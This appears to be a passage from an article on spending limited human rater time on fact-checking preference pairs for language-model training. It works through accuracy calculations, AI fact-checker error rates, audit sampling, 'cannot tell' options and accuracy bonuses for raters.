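The earlier model can compare all three options on pairs where style misleads raters. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and 100 rater hours, or six minutes per pair, and each claim takes two minutes to check. In 200 of the pairs, one of the ten claims is false and should decide the choice. As before, raters who check the false claim recognise it 80% of the time, and raters who miss it choose the correct answer 40% of the time. The table shows label accuracy on pairs of this kind.

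| How raters spend the 100 hours | Pairs labelled | Label accuracy where one error is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| One rater checks one claim | 3,000 | 44.8% |
| Three raters check one claim each and vote | 1,000 | 42.2% |
| One rater checks three claims | 1,000 | 54.4% |
| One rater checks all ten claims | 300 | 88% |

Voting lowers accuracy here because each rater is wrong more often than right. The three raters would do better to share their findings. If any rater who found the error could decide the label, and one rater's choice were used when nobody found it, accuracy would be about 53%, close to that of one rater who checks three claims.

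On these pairs, thorough checking also produces far more information per hour. A rater who checks three claims labels ten pairs an hour, which yields about 0.08 units in total, while a rater who checks all ten claims labels only three pairs an hour but yields about 1.7 units. However, thorough checking leaves 700 of the original 1,000 pairs unlabelled, including many that needed little checking.

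A compromise is to check every pair briefly and then return to the suspicious ones. Two minutes on each pair takes 33 hours. The remaining 67 hours allow 20 minutes each for 200 selected pairs, enough to check all ten claims. If the selection includes a share $r$ of the 200 pairs with a decisive error, label accuracy on those pairs is

$$44.8\% + 43.2\% \times r$$

Spending six minutes on every pair gives 54.4% accuracy, so selection improves accuracy only if $r$ exceeds about 22%. Choosing pairs at random would give an $r$ of 20% and an accuracy of 53.4%, slightly lower than checking every pair because the 20 minutes include rechecking the claim from the first pass. Accuracy would rise to 66.4% if selection caught half of the decisive pairs, and to 79.4% if it caught 80%.

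Even a slightly informative signal therefore justifies selection on these 200 pairs, but the effect on the other 800 matters too. With $r=50\%$, selection produces 24 more correct labels among the decisive pairs. If the shorter first pass lowered accuracy on the other 800 by three points, the 24 correct labels lost would cancel the gain. The example also assumes that raters check the faulty answer, but they wouldn't know in advance which answer that was, and checking both would double the time.

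### Choosing which pairs to check

Disagreement between raters is an obvious guide to where to spend extra hours. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a way to allocate a labelling budget so that estimates of how language models compare are as precise as possible. It assigns more labels to pairs where people tend to disagree and to pairs that have more influence on the estimates. The method doesn't cover fact-checking, but the same pairs could be candidates for deeper checking.

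Collecting a second rating only to find disagreements can cancel the benefit of checking disputed pairs thoroughly. In the example, two raters who each check one claim would disagree on about half of the 200 decisive pairs. If raters are right 90% of the time on the other pairs, they would also disagree on 144 of those. After the second rating, there is only enough time to check 100 of the 243 disputed pairs thoroughly, and accuracy on the decisive pairs is about 52.5%, below the 54.4% from giving every pair six minutes. Disagreement is more useful when a project already collects several ratings per pair, but even then it doesn't reveal errors that every rater misses.

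An AI checker can provide a second opinion using less rater time. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with PhD-level specialists who verified sentences from AI-written research reports in their own fields. On their own, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the sentences with known answers that the researchers had hidden among the rest. In three further rounds, they reviewed only the sentences where an AI checker disagreed with the current label, and compared its evidence and reasoning with those supporting the label. Accuracy rose to 90.9%.

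Those three rounds took 34.5% of the specialists' total time, or about half as long as the initial labelling. The number of disputed sentences fell from 361 in the first review round to 182 in the last. The researchers then used the recorded decisions to simulate reviewing fewer disputes. Reviewing a random half in each round would have raised accuracy to 85.3%, and reviewing a quarter would have raised it to 76.2%.

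The specialists resisted bad advice better than the online raters in the Google DeepMind experiment. In what appears to be the first review round, the specialists were initially right and the AI wrong on about 16% of the hidden sentences. They kept their correct verdict on 13.3% of all hidden sentences and switched on 2.8%. This may be because of their expertise, or because they had committed to a verdict before seeing the AI's.

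The improvement may be smaller in ordinary work. Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 contained an error that the researchers had planted, so anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their score. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored about 84%. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed its work without AI, and the specialists judged single sentences rather than choosing between answers.

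Other signals don't require a second verdict. Software could flag pairs whose answers give different dates or names, though it would miss errors in details that only one answer gives, as in the Suez pair. The routing experiment by Jain and colleagues showed that an AI checker's low confidence is also a useful signal, but it doesn't reveal the mistakes that the checker makes confidently. Giving priority to objective pairs, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* did, at least gives raters questions that research can settle.

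Developers can also prioritize checks where an error could do more harm, such as a wrong drug dose rather than a wrong date in a canal's history. Within an answer, raters can start with the claims that directly answer the user's question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, answers averaged 11.3 claims, and about a quarter of all claims were direct. That is about three per answer, roughly what a rater could check in six minutes at two minutes per claim. Among claims that the evidence settled, about 22% of the direct ones were false, almost the same share as among the supplementary ones. Checking direct claims first would therefore find about as many errors per minute as checking supplementary ones first, but the errors would matter more.

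### Using AI fact-checkers to save time

An AI fact-checker could check every claim and leave raters only the doubtful ones. Huang and colleagues built a checker that cost $1.16 per sentence with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and was right 83.4% of the time. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence and lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Four older tools cost almost nothing to run but were right only 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. With the newer GPT-5, the full checker was right 87.2% of the time. These figures may overstate the checker's accuracy, because the specialists had revised the reference labels after reading its arguments.

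Overall accuracy doesn't show how many false claims a checker lets through. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsupported claims that AI checkers accepted, which is close to the false acceptance rate. On a test with human labels, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer versions, accepted 42.1% of these claims when it worked without searching. The researchers' own checker, a much smaller model that searches only when it is unsure, accepted 35.9%, the lowest share in the comparison. It needed about three searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for earlier tools.

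An audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of both verdicts, so these percentages don't measure the checker's overall accuracy.

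The two findings are compatible because one measures how many of the claims a checker passes are true, and the other measures how many of the false claims it catches. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and a checker passes four of them along with all 90 true ones. About 96% of the claims it passes are true, but it has missed 40% of the false ones. A developer who looks only at the 96% could conclude that raters can safely ignore everything the checker passes.

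The 65% figure is a reason to have a person confirm an apparent error before it changes a preference label. If a checker flags two of ten claims, the rater can examine those two in four minutes instead of checking the whole answer in 20. But if each of the eight unflagged claims has a 3% chance of being false, there is a 22% chance that at least one is false.

AI checkers also seem to be weaker on the claims that matter most, the ones that directly answer the question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* gave six models a claim and the text of a relevant web page, and all six were less accurate on direct claims than on supplementary ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right on 67.0% of direct claims and 77.0% of supplementary ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right on 70.7% and 74.7%. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the six models, including Sonnet 5. Until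 the pattern is confirmed, it makes sense to have human raters check the direct claims.

A second way to save time is to have AI find the evidence and leave the verdict to the rater. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional raters with fact-checking experience reviewed the complete records of 20 AI research sessions and judged about 8,800 items, including claims and steps in the AI's work. With the source pages in front of them, they took 10 to 20 seconds per item. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 before they discussed their differences.

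At 20 seconds per claim, a rater could check all ten claims in one answer in just over three minutes. Checking one answer in each of the 1,000 pairs would take 56 hours and checking both would take 111, so raters could fully check nearly every pair within the original budget. Label accuracy on the 200 decisive pairs would be close to 88% if raters still recognised false claims 80% of the time. These figures are optimistic because the pages might not contain the right evidence, and the raters in this study could reuse what they had read from one claim to the next. In Si and colleagues' study, people given ten passages per claim needed 2.5 minutes per claim.

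### Audit samples and "cannot tell"

None of these signals will reveal a mistake that raters and AI checkers share. Developers can look for such mistakes by having skilled raters thoroughly check a random sample of pairs, including ones on which everyone agreed. An audit of 100 pairs with ten claims in each answer would take 67 hours at two minutes per claim. If 80% of the labels proved correct, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

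That audit would use two-thirds of a 100-hour budget but less than 1% of a 10,000-hour one, because its precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. Large projects therefore have little reason not to measure their error rate. A random sample would contain only about 20 pairs with a decisive error, too few to measure accuracy on them well. To include more of them, developers could sample suspicious pairs more heavily and then give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

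An audit corrects only the labels in the sample, but it can show whether the mistakes favour longer or more confident answers. Developers can also combine a few verified labels with many quicker ones. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) proposes a method that learns how to divide a fixed budget between verified labels, preference labels and labels from an AI model. The method combines all three into a statistical estimate and does not train a chatbot.

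Raters can also avoid adding bad labels if the task lets them answer "cannot tell". In the example, a rater who checks three claims finds the decisive error in 24% of the 200 pairs. If raters chose an answer only when they had found an error, they would produce 48 correct labels and no wrong ones. If they had to choose every time, they would produce about 109 correct labels and 91 wrong ones, which would mostly cancel out.

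However, raters don't know when they have missed an error. Most of the other 800 pairs have no decisive error, and raters who said "cannot tell" on all of them would throw away useful judgements about clarity and completeness. Raters could instead record first which answer has the more accurate facts, with "no difference found" as an option, and then which answer they prefer overall. Developers could then decide how much weight to give a preference that rests only on style.

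Raters will use a "cannot tell" option only if it doesn't count against them. Jain and colleagues asked raters to avoid "Can't confidently assess" and scored it as incorrect. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a bonus based on the same scores would encourage guessing.

### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for accuracy could persuade raters to use their time better, but the evidence so far is weak. In the Google DeepMind experiment, offering raters double hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy made them slower without clearly improving their accuracy. The specialists recruited by Huang and colleagues knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment, but working alone they judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. There was no comparison group on flat pay, so we don't know whether they would have done worse without the incentive.

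A bonus also requires enough test questions, because luck matters more in a short test. Even with 50 hidden questions and a pass mark of 80%, a rater who is right 70% of the time earns the bonus 8% of the time, and one who is right 85% of the time misses it 12% of the time. At six minutes each, the 50 questions take each rater five hours, which is practical only if raters stay on the project long enough.

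Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing. If raters' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions $n$. But a more precise test lets raters safely relax until they are just above the pass mark, so the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore cuts it by slightly more than half.

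The researchers recommend checking raters with hidden questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 online raters, ordinary-looking preference pairs separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The experiment did not compare a bonus with flat pay.

Their way of choosing the questions is a poor fit for fact-checking. They picked the pairs on which a reward model was most certain, and on most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choices matched the human labels for more than 90% of those pairs. But if people and the reward model both prefer smooth prose, a pair like the Suez one could enter the test with the wrong answer marked as correct, and the rater who looked up the date would lose the bonus. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyse an alternative,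 which is to monitor whether raters are consistent with themselves. This avoids relying on an expert's taste, but a rater who always falls for confident writing would be perfectly consistent. Pairs from a thorough audit make better hidden questions, because someone has already established which answer is accurate.
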